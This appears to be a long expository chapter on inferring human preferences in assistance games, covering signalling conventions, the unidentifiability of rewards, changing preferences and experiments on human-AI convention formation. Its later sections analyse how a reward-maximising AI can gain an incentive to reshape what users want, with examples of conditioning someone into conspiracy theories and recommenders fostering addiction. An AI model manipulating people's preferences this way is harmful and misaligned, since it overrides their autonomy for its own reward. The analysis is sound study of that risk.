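Some tasks don't allow a useful reversal of the convention. In the block game from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a human who wants the low shape can't ask for it by putting a block on top, because that block already spoils the shape.

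### Having a value and revealing it

The same two staples signal opposite values of θ under the two conventions, but a human with θ = 1 wants paperclips under both. The reversed equilibrium is therefore not evidence against a fixed reward parameter.

The convention affects whether a robot can recover θ from behaviour, because recovering θ requires the probability of each action given each θ, and the convention changes these probabilities. At θ = 1, the human chooses two staples with probability 1 under the reversed code and 0 under the natural one. A robot that assumes the wrong code can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still become certain of the opposite of the truth. That θ exists independently of interpretation is an assumption of the model, and no calculation within the model could refute it. Someone who believes that interaction helps to constitute a person's values would reject this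 assumption, but the existence of two codes is not an argument for doing so.

In their 2016 analysis, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the players agree on a plan before the human sees θ. They acknowledge in a footnote that several optimal pairs of policies would create a coordination problem, which they leave to future work. Choosing the plan with the highest reward would be enough in the paperclips game, where the natural code is better by about one point, but not with the buttons, where the two plans tie.

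### Values and ways of choosing

The convention is only one part of what connects a person's wants to her actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) represents the whole connection as a planner, a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy p(R). The planner contains all of the person's rationality, habits and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann then imagine an observer who knows her policy π completely and so can predict everything she will do. The observer still has to split π into a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π.

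Their Theorem 1 implies that any reward function can be part of such a split, because for any R and π, the planner that returns π whatever the reward is satisfies p(R) = π. Suppose Ines takes down the coffee tin every morning. She may want coffee and be good at getting it, but her behaviour fits equally well with wanting nothing and taking the tin anyway, or with hating coffee and reliably choosing the worst action for her own goals. Whatever the observer does on her behalf, some reward function that fits her behaviour gives that choice at least half the maximum possible regret.

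Earlier work on inverse reinforcement learning had also found that different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. If the agent is known to be optimal, watching it in enough different environments removes all the ambiguity except harmless rescaling. But if we don't know how rational the agent is, more environments may not help, because the perverse explanation of Ines's mornings can also fit what she does in every other kitchen.

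An obvious remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it, which is a standard formal version of Occam's razor. They then construct three absurd explanations that are nearly as simple as any explanation of π can be:

- The person has zero reward for everything, and her planner returns π regardless.
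- She gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what π does in each state and 0 for anything else, and her planner greedily maximises the immediate reward.
- She gets −1 for doing exactly what π does and 0 for anything else, and her planner greedily minimises the immediate reward.

Any correct explanation is enough to compute the policy π, by applying its planner to its reward function. A short program can then turn π into any of the three explanations, so the simplest correct explanation can be only slightly simpler than these.

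Simplicity also fails to separate a reward function from its negative. Define the planner −p by −p(R) = p(−R). If p and R explain someone's behaviour, then −p and −R explain it too, because the two minus signs cancel, and the second explanation takes only a few more symbols to write down. If p presses the button whose colour matches the object the person wants, −p presses the other one, which is the reversed button code. A person who uses this code isn't irrational, since she gets what she wants from any robot that knows it, but an observer who ruled out all perverse planners would rule her out.

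The noisily rational model has the same ambiguity. In a one-step choice, the probabilities depend only on the product of β and the reward, so flipping the sign of both leaves them unchanged. Modellers rule this out by requiring β to be positive, which is a reasonable assumption about people but is not learned from their behaviour.

The last step of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is a conjecture that any explanation people would accept as reasonable is much more complex than the absurd ones. A reasonable explanation would have to specify the size of every bias. For example, in an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as rational also differ between cultures and individuals, so an explanation consistent with those judgements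 contains information that isn't in the behaviour.

One of several possible replies the paper itself raises is that program length depends on the programming language. A language could be designed in which the reasonable explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as negation are short, and admit that what makes a language reasonable is an open problem. This gap in the proof is of little help to a designer, because choosing a language that favours the right answer would be another way of putting the answer in by hand.

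Another reply is that biases may be the best use of limited computing power, in which case people are more rational than they look. Armstrong and Mindermann think this idea is extremely hard to apply, and object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. Asking Ines what she wants doesn't settle the matter either, because her answers are more behaviour to interpret and people's views of their own rationality are unstable. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued for one answer to a decision puzzle, some of their participants changed their minds about which answer was rational.

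People constantly interpret one another and often agree, and this objection limits the result more than any other. Armstrong and Mindermann accept it and conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation, about what others are likely to want and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small set of them, with enough data, will be enough to identify the reward. The bound that Hong and colleagues proved in 2022 shows how much such assumptions can achieve. If the robot's human model is nearly right and meets their condition, its estimate of θ will be nearly right too. But the bound assumes a nearly right model, which, by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, the robot can't infer from behaviour and simplicity alone.

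### How a convention gets settled

The economist Thomas Schelling proposed in 1960 that people coordinate on focal points, solutions that stand out to everyone involved. Lazarski and Fisac give the example of noon as a default meeting time. Matching colours stand out in the same way, and Fisac and colleagues expect that robots will need to account for focal points to work well with people. Their equations can't do this yet, because they contain only actions, beliefs and payoffs, and swapping the two colours changes none of these.

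Literal behaviour provides a default meaning that a robot can calculate. Lazarski and Fisac's method starts from a human who ignores the robot, and they describe her as the "implicit saliency model" that resolves ambiguity. In the paperclips game, this start leads to the natural code. The code stays the same through further rounds in which the human and robot anticipate each other, so the reversed code never arises, although it is also an equilibrium.

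This default doesn't work for the buttons. A human who ignores the robot has no reason to prefer either button, so a literal robot learns nothing from a press. A human who anticipates that robot has no preference either, so repeating the reasoning never produces one. Lazarski and Fisac's algorithm would flag the game as outside the class it can solve. Literal meaning can settle a convention for actions that themselves accomplish part of the task, but buttons, gestures and most words need another way to settle one.

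A convention may form through repetition. *From partners to populations* (2021) models a speaker who is unsure what two short expressions mean to her listener. At first, she does best to use both together, because the longer message is more likely to be understood. Each success makes it more probable that either expression would work alone, until one is informative enough and she can use it with less effort. The two expressions start out equal, so which one she first uses alone is a matter of chance. Once it succeeds, it remains her most probable choice in later rounds.

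Pairs of people also carry their conventions from one task to the next. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2021) reports a study of 23 human pairs who saw each other's actions after each try but could not otherwise communicate. They coordinated better on a new task when its best actions resembled those of the old task. If people do the same with machines, users will bring existing conventions to a new robot, which will have no record of how those conventions formed.

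### A mouse that could work either way

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, had people and a machine develop a convention together. Twelve participants used a mouse to move a cursor from the centre of a screen to a target. An interface rotated their commands by an angle that was random at first. It had no information about where the target was or whether the cursor had reached it. It kept each angle for ten attempts, scored it and chose another, for up to 30 angles and 300 attempts.

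The score was the mutual information between the participant's command x and the cursor's change from state s to state s′:

I(x; (s, s′)) = H(x) − H(x | s, s′).

H measures unpredictability. An angle scores well if people give a wide range of commands and the cursor's movement reveals which command they gave. This scoring assumes that people's commands become noisier when an interface confuses them.

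After less than 30 minutes of training, the interface was clearly better than random angles at getting people to their targets. Participants tended to wander in curves at first, but to move in straight lines after 150 attempts. The angle usually settled near either 0 degrees, where the mouse worked normally, or 180 degrees, where every movement went the opposite way. Reddy and colleagues comment that people find a full reversal easy to understand and compensate for.

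These two outcomes are much like the two pairings of buttons and objects. If people handle both equally well, the score can't distinguish them, because swapping the labels on a set of commands doesn't change how much information they carry. Human psychology ruled out the angles in between, since people find it hard to steer through an odd rotation. The interface also learned how to carry out commands without forming a belief about θ, which here is the position of the target the commands were meant to reach.

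The experiment was small. The interface had only one number to learn, or eight in the most complex version, whose only user was the first author, playing the video game Lunar Lander with hand gestures. After 200 attempts, touching the index finger to the thumb, a gesture nobody had chosen in advance, fired the right thruster, and the lander occasionally landed safely.

### Agreeing on names for pictures

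Later experiments have used language. In the usual game, one player describes a picture and the other has to pick it out from a set. The picture takes the place of θ, since only the player describing it knows which one it is. Human pairs usually start with long descriptions and end up using only a word or two.

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a model to do the same by having models play the game with each other. For each picture, the training favoured the shortest description that worked. People then listened to the trained model in one game and a comparison model in another, completing 126 games with photographs and 120 with tangrams, abstract figures made of simple shapes. Over a game with photographs, the trained model's messages became 41 percent shorter and people's success rose by 16 percent.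 With tangrams, the messages became 29 percent shorter and success rose by 27 percent. Training for success alone made the messages slightly longer over a game, and training for brevity alone made them harder to understand.

In these games, only the machine spoke, whereas in an assistance game the person does the signalling. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, had the players take turns speaking. They tested GPT-5 in October 2025 without special training for the game. Each pair played 50 rounds with the same ten tangrams, and the 109 participants were not told whether their partner was a person.

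| Pair | Correct at the start | Correct at the end | Words per description at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |

Human pairs and GPT-5 pairs could each form conventions, but mixed pairs improved only modestly. People mostly described the figures by what they resembled, such as an ice skater, while pairs of GPT-5 relied heavily on geometry. When people proposed short names, GPT-5 often failed to adopt them.

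In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to use comparisons and to shorten its descriptions as the game went on. GPT-5 then reused more of its wording when a description had worked, and the mixed pairs' messages were about as short as those of human pairs, but the mixed pairs still made more mistakes. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners also need shared biases in how they interpret what they are told. This is a problem for focal points, which only help if the same things stand out to both players. Newer models' interpretations of tangrams may be closer to people's, but a robot's designer would have to check this.

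A machine can also let the person decide. Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*, had 69 people each play a naming game with one of three kinds of computer partner. The person and the computer each saw only part of the information about the same object, and they took turns proposing a sign for it. One partner accepted any sign that fitted its own view of the object at least as well as its current sign, and sometimes accepted a worse one. Another accepted every proposal, and the third rejected them all.

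The selective partner converged with people on signs that reflected what both had seen, and did so significantly better than the partner that rejected everything. But Okumura and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the selective partner and the one that always accepted. With only 69 participants, this doesn't prove that the two are equally good, but it does suggest that simply adopting the user's signs is a sensible baseline for more sophisticated methods.

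Players in all of these language games either learned after each round which picture their partner had meant or knew from the start that they were discussing the same object. A household robot has neither kind of help. If it has learned to respond to the blue button with the blue object and Ines then presses red, she may want something else or may have started using the buttons differently. The robot can't tell which from the press alone.

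## Can changing preferences be rewritten as a fixed parameter?

When Ines presses the red button after months of pressing the blue one, she may want something new. A fixed θ seems to rule out such a change. A defender of the fixed parameter can reply that θ only has to contain what stays the same about her, which may include how her tastes change.

Many apparent changes in preference can be described without changing θ. If Ines wants coffee at eight and tea at four, θ can be the constant preference "coffee in the morning, tea in the afternoon", with the time of day as part of the state. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of someone who doesn't want breakfast because they have just eaten it, and find it debatable whether this is a change in reward. They also think it strange to speak of a new reward function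 when only the person's beliefs have changed. If Ines gives up coffee because she has read that it is bad for her, she may still care about the same things.

### A constant that contains the changes

Suppose instead that Ines goes off coffee in June for no reason that anyone can find in the kitchen. Let h_t be the record of everything that both players have seen and done before round t. Let φ (phi) be a constant that describes how her tastes depend on the date and on this record. Her taste in round t is then

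θ_t = f(φ, t, h_t).

To turn this into a CIRL game, add the round number and the record to the state, so that ŝ_t = (s_t, t, h_t), and define a new reward function:

R̂(ŝ_t, a^H, a^R; φ) = R(s_t, a^H, a^R; f(φ, t, h_t)).

φ is drawn at random before play, Ines sees it, and it never changes. The resulting game has every component of the original definition, with φ in place of θ. This version is a reconstruction that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't discuss, but it fits their definition. If luck affects her tastes, φ can list in advance how each piece of luck will turn out. If f doesn't depend on the record, the change in her tastes is exogenous, meaning it doesn't depend on what the robot does.

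Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for a single agent in a dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP), a decision problem in which the reward parameter can change and the AI's actions can affect it. For any objective U that gives every complete history a score, there is an ordinary MDP with one fixed reward function and exactly the same optimal policies (Theorem 2). The proof constructs this MDP by including the whole history in the state and setting the reward to zero until the last step, when it equals the history's score under U.

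So the rewriting always works. But this means no behaviour could be evidence against a fixed φ, so we learn nothing about Ines from knowing that one exists. The defence therefore depends on the drawbacks of the rewriting.

One drawback is that φ can take far more values than θ. If Ines might want either of two drinks on each of 50 mornings, φ has 2^50 possible values, or about a million billion, where θ had two. The Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues had more than 10^400 possible blueprints even with a fixed goal. For a builder who might change her mind once, φ would have to specify two blueprints, which gives more than 10^800 pairs before counting when she might change her mind.

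### What Ines would have to know

Because Ines sees φ before play starts, she knows in January that she will stop liking coffee in June. She would act on this, perhaps by teaching the robot her June preferences while it still makes her coffee every morning. A robot that expected this would search her January behaviour for hints about her summer preferences. Real people know some of their future tastes, such as wanting cold drinks in hot weather, but not all.

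A more believable assumption is that Ines knows what she wants today and learns what she wants tomorrow only when tomorrow comes. She then receives new private information every round, but the original reduction to a POMDP relied on θ being the only thing she knew that the robot didn't. Whether the reduction still works depends on how much of this information the planner has to track.

The coordinator in that reduction comes from control theory. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) developed it in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* for teams whose members keep receiving private observations. In their example, two players see a shared binary signal, each also sees a private one, and each then chooses one of two actions. Each player has 16 strategies, so there are 256 pairs to compare. A coordinator who sees the shared signal can treat its two values separately,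 with 16 pairs of rules for each, and needs only 32 comparisons. But each rule has to cover everything a player might privately know, so the rules grow if private information accumulates.

*Optimal decentralized control of coupled subsystems with control sharing* (Mahajan, 2011) proves that players lose nothing by forgetting the past values of their private states if two conditions hold. The first is that each player sees the current value of its private state and everyone's past actions. The second is that the next private state depends only on the present one, the shared state, the actions and independent noise.

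An assistance game with a changing θ fits Mahajan's model, though Mahajan writes about communication networks, if the robot's private state is a constant. Ines needs to know her current θ but not its past values. The robot needs the state of the kitchen and a belief about her current θ, which it updates after each action and then adjusts for the chance that her taste has changed. The POMDP has |S|·|Θ| hidden states, the same number as when θ was fixed. The reduction therefore still works if θ evolves by a known rule and Ines always sees its current value. The rule may let the robot's actions affect her tastes, since this doesn't change the size of the problem.

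If Ines knows the rule and the robot doesn't, we can treat the unknown part of the rule as a second private quantity alongside θ. For example, if the robot doesn't know whether she tires of a drink slowly or quickly, the number of hidden states doubles.

The problem grows much faster when Ines has to learn φ as well. In Mahajan's second model, the players see their private states only through noise, so each player's belief about their own state takes the state's place. The robot then needs a probability distribution over the beliefs Ines might hold. This brings back exactly one level of the regress of beliefs about beliefs.

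Suppose Ines is playing the bandit game of Chan and colleagues and has tried each of four options 12 times, and each trial either pleased her or didn't. The robot knows how often she tried each option but not how many of those trials pleased her, so her tallies could be any of 13^4, or 28,561, combinations.

### Lessons that expire

Suppose the robot is 95 percent sure that Ines wants coffee, and that her taste switches between coffee and tea with a probability of 10 percent each round. This is a very small regime-switching model, a kind of model in which the parameters behind a person's choices jump from one setting to another. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) lists such models among the established ways of representing preferences that change. If b is the robot's belief in coffee, a round without new evidence turns it into

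b′ = 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b).

The 95 percent falls to 86, 79, 73, 68 and then about 65 after five rounds. If nothing else happens, it ends up at 50. With a fixed θ, it would have stayed at 95.

The human therefore never finishes teaching. In the paperclips game, the human teaches once and the robot then works alone. Here, even if a lesson makes the robot certain of the human's taste today, the robot will be only 90 percent sure of it tomorrow.

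A robot that ignores the switching does worse in another way, because it adapts slowly when preferences change. Take the noisily rational Ines who picks the right tin 88 percent of the time, and suppose she reaches for the coffee on 20 mornings in a row. Her taste then changes, and she starts reaching for the tea. A robot that assumes θ is fixed needs 20 mornings of tea to get back to fifty-fifty. A robot that expects a 10 percent chance of a switch each morning is 88 percent sure of tea after two mornings of tea. But this robot is also easy to mislead, since one accidental reach for the tea lowers its confidence in coffee from 98 to 51 percent.

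The decline to 65 percent assumes that silence carries no information. If the robot knows that Ines always announces a change, a quiet week is good evidence that nothing has changed, and its belief stays at 95 percent. Mahajan describes the same arrangement between a mobile phone and its network. The phone can track its own location, which changes in a random but predictable way, but the network must search for the phone when a call comes in. The phone can spare the network this search by registering its location, but registering uses resources. As long as her tastes keep changing, Ines faces the same choice between letting the robot guess and making the effort to update it.

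The 10 percent figure is illustrative, but people do reverse their choices at similar rates. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Their analysis covers 404 participants who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, and participants changed their answers to these 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the comparison.

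Some of this instability is noise around a fixed θ. Answers were least stable where the patients' advantages were most evenly balanced, as the noisily rational model predicts. But if noise were the only cause, sessions a week apart would agree as well as neighbouring ones. When Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session's answers, the models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Some participants also came to rely on fewer of the patients' features, which could reflect a considered view or boredom. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone are a poor guide to why someone's preferences changed.

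Current AI assistants face the same problem with old evidence. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of how well language models keep up with a user over many conversations, treats the user's preferences as a hidden state that can change. A model that relies on an outdated preference ranks its answers by a reward that the user no longer has. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), another such test, follows 1,554 interests of its user personas over time. The personas keep returning to 77 percent of these interests, so remembering them is safe. Many of the failures came from building an answer around an expired interest, such as planning a cruise.

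### Whose judgement goes into the total?

The reward function R̂ scores each round by the taste Ines has in that round. Choosing this scoring rule involves a value judgment. Carroll and colleagues call the total the real-time reward and give an example in which it is open to dispute. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food.

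Suppose Alice's preference changes exogenously and the story lasts ten evenings. On the first four she wants the assistant to refuse, and on the last six she wants the food. Each evening scores 1 if the assistant does what the version of Alice who is judging approves of, and −1 if it doesn't.

| Assistant's policy | Each evening judged by Alice that evening | Every evening judged by Alice on the first |
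|---|---|---|
| Refuses four times, then orders | 10 | −2 |
| Refuses every time | −2 | 10 |

Each column is the total of a fixed reward function, and both functions use the same φ. The first uses the taste f(φ, t, h_t) in round t, while the second uses the taste from the first evening in every round. An assistant that knew φ completely could predict every one of Alice's tastes, but it still would not know which column to maximise.

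Carroll and colleagues conclude that putting θ into the state either amounts to choosing the real-time reward or leaves the choice of reward open. A defender of the fixed parameter could extend φ to include how Alice weighs her earlier and later judgements. Alice would then have to know that too, and she may have no settled view. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a person has a single "true reward function", and expect that designers couldn't access it even if it existed.

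For hot drinks, this drawback is negligible. At eight, Ines has no opinion about what she should drink at four, so her tastes at different hours never conflict. The drawback matters when people care at one time about what happens at another, as they do with their health, savings and children, and a robot will encounter more of these cases the longer it operates.

### A sequence fixed before play

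Ananthakrishnan and colleagues don't need a known rule for how θ changes. In their July 2026 game, nature fixes the sequence of preferences θ⁽¹⁾, …, θ⁽ᵀ⁾ beforehand. This sequence works as a φ, since it is constant and play can't affect it, but neither player has to know it in advance and it doesn't have to follow any pattern.

They measure the players' shortfall by the α-assistance regret:

α · max over (π_H, π_A) of Σ_t r(π_H, π_A; θ⁽ᵗ⁾) − Σ_t r(π_H⁽ᵗ⁾, π_A⁽ᵗ⁾; θ⁽ᵗ⁾).

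π_H is the human's policy and π_A is the assistant's. The second sum is the reward the players earned, and the first is the benchmark set by the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight. This benchmark lets the preference vary freely but keeps the code the players use to communicate fixed. In both sums, each round is scored by that round's preference, so this too is a real-time reward.

For α = 1 − 1/e, the total regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), or T^(1/2) with an agreed code, ignoring logarithms. Dividing by T gives the per-round rates described earlier, but the average may take a long time to shrink. The first bound also contains the factor M_H^(5/4) · M_A^(3/4), where M_H and M_A are the numbers of actions available to the human and the assistant. With four actions each, this factor is 16, and 16 · T^(3/4) is smaller than T only after 65,536 rounds, or about 180 years at one breakfast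 a day. With a code agreed beforehand, the same rough calculation gives about 1,000 rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that the dependence on the number of actions may be loose, so results in real play could be much better.

The limit of 1 − 1/e applies even if Ines's preferences come from a known distribution that never changes. If she has k gestures, the robot can give at most k different responses to them. The pair wants the k responses that together satisfy as many of her possible preferences as they can, which is the maximum coverage problem. No efficient algorithm for this problem can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e of the best answer unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

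The benchmark is low when preferences last for many days. Suppose Ines can only nod or shake her head, and she wants each of four drinks for 50 days in a row. A robot that responds only to today's gesture can be right at most half the time, so the guarantee approaches 63 percent of one half, or about 32 percent. If Ines and the robot agreed on a code, a robot that also remembered yesterday's gesture could work out the drink in two days and be right for the other 48.

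The guarantee can fail when nature responds to the history of play, as it does in the game with ten preferences and nine signals. The proof works for any such game with N preferences and N − 1 signals, where N is at least three. Given the history, the two players choose their policies independently. Suppose they get each of the first N − 1 preferences right more than half the time. Each of these preferences then needs a signal that the assistant usually reads as that preference, and no signal can do this for two of them. That uses up all the signals, so the players get the last preference right at most half the time. Nature can therefore always find a preference that they get right no more than half the time. The best pair of policies in hindsight would have been right in at least (N − 1)/N of the rounds, so the regret for α = 1 is at least

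T · (N − 2) / (2N).

This shortfall grows as fast as T, so its average never shrinks to zero. That doesn't always contradict the positive result, because the algorithms are guaranteed only 63 percent of the benchmark. With four preferences, the score of one half is still above the guarantee, since 63 percent of the three-quarters benchmark is about 47 percent. In this game, the guarantee fails only when there are five or more preferences.

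The φ construction works whether preferences change with time or in response to past events, because f can depend on both. The distinction is crucial for these algorithms, though. When preferences respond to the players' actions, the benchmark becomes hard to interpret, because a better pair of policies would have faced a different sequence of preferences.

### Changing her mind or finding out

If φ is fixed, every change in Ines's taste can be redescribed as her learning more about a φ she had all along. But discovering a taste still differs in practice from acquiring one. Ines can find out by drinking tea in April whether she already likes it, but however much she drinks, she can't find out that she will start to like it in June.

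Some of what looks like preference change in real life may be discovery, as in the bandit game. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which people's choices changed their preferences through learning and inference, mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain.

A robot that only watches a person may be unable to tell changing tastes from fixed tastes that the person is still exploring. Suppose Ines has fixed tastes that she is still exploring, and coffee pleases her on nine days out of ten and tea on five. She asks for the same drink again if it pleased her and for the other if it didn't, a strategy Chan and colleagues call win-stay-lose-shift. She therefore switches from coffee to tea 10 percent of the time and from tea to coffee 50 percent of the time. Now suppose a second Ines always knows what she wants and asks for it, but her taste moves from coffee to tea with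 a probability of 10 percent and back with a probability of 50 percent. If the robot always brings what they ask for, the two produce exactly the same pattern of requests, even though the best way to help each of them is different.

| | Pleased if the robot brings what she asks for | Pleased if it always brings coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tastes, still exploring | 83% of days | 90% of days |
| Changing tastes | 100% of days | 83% of days |

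A robot can do harm by mistaking a learner for someone who already knows her tastes. In 2019, Chan and colleagues simulated 50 rounds with four options and five learning strategies. When the human used win-stay-lose-shift, a robot that knew her strategy raised the total reward by 3.75 points, while one that assumed she was a noisy expert lowered it by 1.97. That assumption was worse than not helping for four of the five strategies.

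A robot that accounts for the human's learning can try options on her behalf. Chan and colleagues prove that if she most often suggests whatever has the best record so far, the robot can ensure that the pair almost always ends up with the best option. It brings every option occasionally, but less often over time, and otherwise carries out her most frequent suggestion. This would help Ines, who gave up tea after a stale cup, because the robot would still bring her tea occasionally.

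A bad learner can be easy to help. The win-stay-lose-shift human never settles on one drink by herself, but the robot can always tell from her next request whether the last drink pleased her, so it can do as well as if it had observed the rewards directly. In the simulations, the pair lost 3.5 points compared with always choosing the best option, while the best unassisted learner lost 3.2.

No people took part in these simulations, and a robot with the wrong model of how someone learns often did harm. However, a follow-up, *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020), found that treating the demonstrator as a learner was enough for good inference in most cases, even when the robot got the details of the learning process wrong. In several settings, learners also revealed more about their rewards than demonstrators whose behaviour never changed. For example, someone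 who tries coffee, tea and cocoa may show how she ranks tea against cocoa, which an expert who drinks coffee every day never does.

The robot can tell the two versions of Ines apart by occasionally disobeying. Suppose it brings tea when she asked for coffee. The explorer responds to the drink she got, so half the time she asks for another tea. The Ines with changing tastes responds to her current taste, so nine times out of ten she asks for coffee again. The test relies on her tastes being exogenous. If an unexpected cup of tea could give her a taste for tea, the test would mislead the robot.

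## What happens when the robot can change what the human wants?

Suppose an unexpected cup of tea does give Ines a taste for tea. The robot can then please her either by bringing what she wants or by getting her to want what is easy to bring. If the coffee is on the top shelf and the tea is within reach, a robot that maximises her satisfaction over the year may do best to spend the first week turning her into a tea drinker. She will be content afterwards, but she might have refused if she had known the plan.

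Carroll and colleagues designed the DR-MDP in 2024 to analyse cases like this. It keeps the states S and the possible parameters Θ of a CIRL game, and every θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′). The main difference is the transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of each next state and next parameter, so the AI's action a can change θ as well as the kitchen. The person takes no actions in this model, and the AI knows both θ and the rule by which it changes. Carroll and colleagues argue that assuming this knowledge strengthens their conclusions, since the problems they find can't be due to the AI's ignorance.

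θ is also broader here than in an assistance game. It stands for the person's whole "cognitive state", including beliefs and moods, because the usual methods for learning rewards from people don't separate these from preferences. And each θ assigns a score to every step, even a step at which the person has a different θ. Ines the coffee drinker can therefore score the cups that Ines the tea drinker will get.

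### Compared with doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against an inaction policy, π_noop, under which the AI does nothing at every step. The person may still change, but does so naturally. If H is the horizon, the number of steps the AI plans for, then a policy π influences the person when

P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop).

An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person.

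This definition includes side effects, so an AI rewarded only for acting at random would have an incentive for influence if its random actions happened to change people. Some earlier definitions counted only cases in which the system gains from the change itself. The broader definition also covers influence whether it is good or bad, so it applies to a maths tutor as well as a manipulator.

The definition is clear only if it is clear what counts as doing nothing. In their news recommender example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. A household robot can do nothing on its first day by standing in a corner. But if it stops working after a year, when Ines has come to rely on it, stopping will affect her too. The right comparison is with the year she would have had without the robot, which nobody can observe.

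A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal for every θ that the person could come to have. Finding the best policy then requires deciding whose judgement to use.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Bob starts in his natural state. At each step, an AI can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he goes back to his natural state. The two versions of Bob score the AI's actions as follows.

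| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Before the AI influences him, Bob wants it never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a conspiracy theorist. After it influences him, he wants it always to show them, even if he recovered. No policy is best under both sets of preferences, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

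Suppose the AI maximises real-time reward, which scores each step by the θ that Bob has at that step. If it always shows conspiracies, natural Bob scores the first step and influenced Bob scores the rest, so the total is

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200.

Doing nothing earns 10H. Showing conspiracies earns more when 90H is above 200, which happens from the third step onwards.

| Steps | Does nothing | Always shows conspiracies |
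|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Converting Bob loses 110 points at the first step and gains 90 at every step after that, so a longer horizon gives the AI more time to make up the loss. If natural Bob scored all ten steps, he would give the same policy −1,000.

Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same states, transitions and rewards as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. Tired Diana doesn't want nudges, but once she has energy, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people who think natural Bob's judgement should overrule the other Bob's will side with energised Diana. If both intuitions are right, no general rule based only on the mathematics can give the right answer in both cases. The model may leave out whatever makes the cases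 different, such as how the influence works. Carroll and colleagues accept this as a partial explanation, but doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant from people and include it in the model.

Real-time reward can even favour a change that every version of the person opposes. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, the person initially scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but after being influenced scores them at 25 and 20. Both versions prefer inaction by 5 points. Over ten steps, inaction earns 50, while influencing the person nine times and then stopping earns 185, because the influenced version scores both options higher. The comparison depends on adding the two versions' scores as if they used the same scale. Someone who thinks the higher scores reflect a happier life might accept the change. Carroll and colleagues would respect the person's autonomy and choose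 inaction, since both versions prefer it.

### Patience and short-sightedness

Theorem 1 of the 2024 paper generalises the pattern in Bob's example. It applies to a finite, deterministic DR-MDP with two reward parameters. The person starts with one, can switch to the other only if the AI takes a particular influence action in a state it can reach, and can't switch back. If the best long-run average real-time reward is higher after influence than without it, every policy that maximises real-time reward will influence the person if the horizon is long enough.

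The proof compares a one-time loss of reward with a gain that keeps growing. Reaching the influence action takes a limited number of steps, so the AI can lose only a limited amount of reward on the way. After that, the higher average reward adds a little at every step. Bob's example falls outside the theorem because he recovers whenever the AI stops, but the arithmetic is similar.

Even a tiny difference in average satisfaction can give the robot a reason to change what the human wants. Suppose the robot can satisfy a tea-drinking Ines on 96 percent of mornings and a coffee-drinking Ines on 95 percent, and that changing her taste for good takes five mornings of unwanted tea. The higher success rate makes up for those five mornings 480 mornings after the robot starts. A robot that planned two years ahead would therefore change her taste, while one that planned only a month ahead would leave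 it alone.

Shortening the horizon doesn't remove every incentive for influence. Clickbait earns a high score immediately but makes the reader disillusioned with later recommendations. A recommender that plans one step ahead chooses clickbait because it ignores this later effect, which a longer horizon can take into account. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a recommender with a longer horizon could also discover how to make its users addicted, which takes many steps. In one artificial example, influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, because its benefits take a while to appear and later fade.

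A designer may not know how far ahead a system effectively plans. Some recommenders choose one item at a time but rank items by predicted viewing time for the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly deploying and retraining such a system can lead to the same policy as planning for the whole session, if its predictions are accurate enough. Real recommenders are less tidy than this, and we don't yet know how much that limits their influence on users.

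### The reluctant poet

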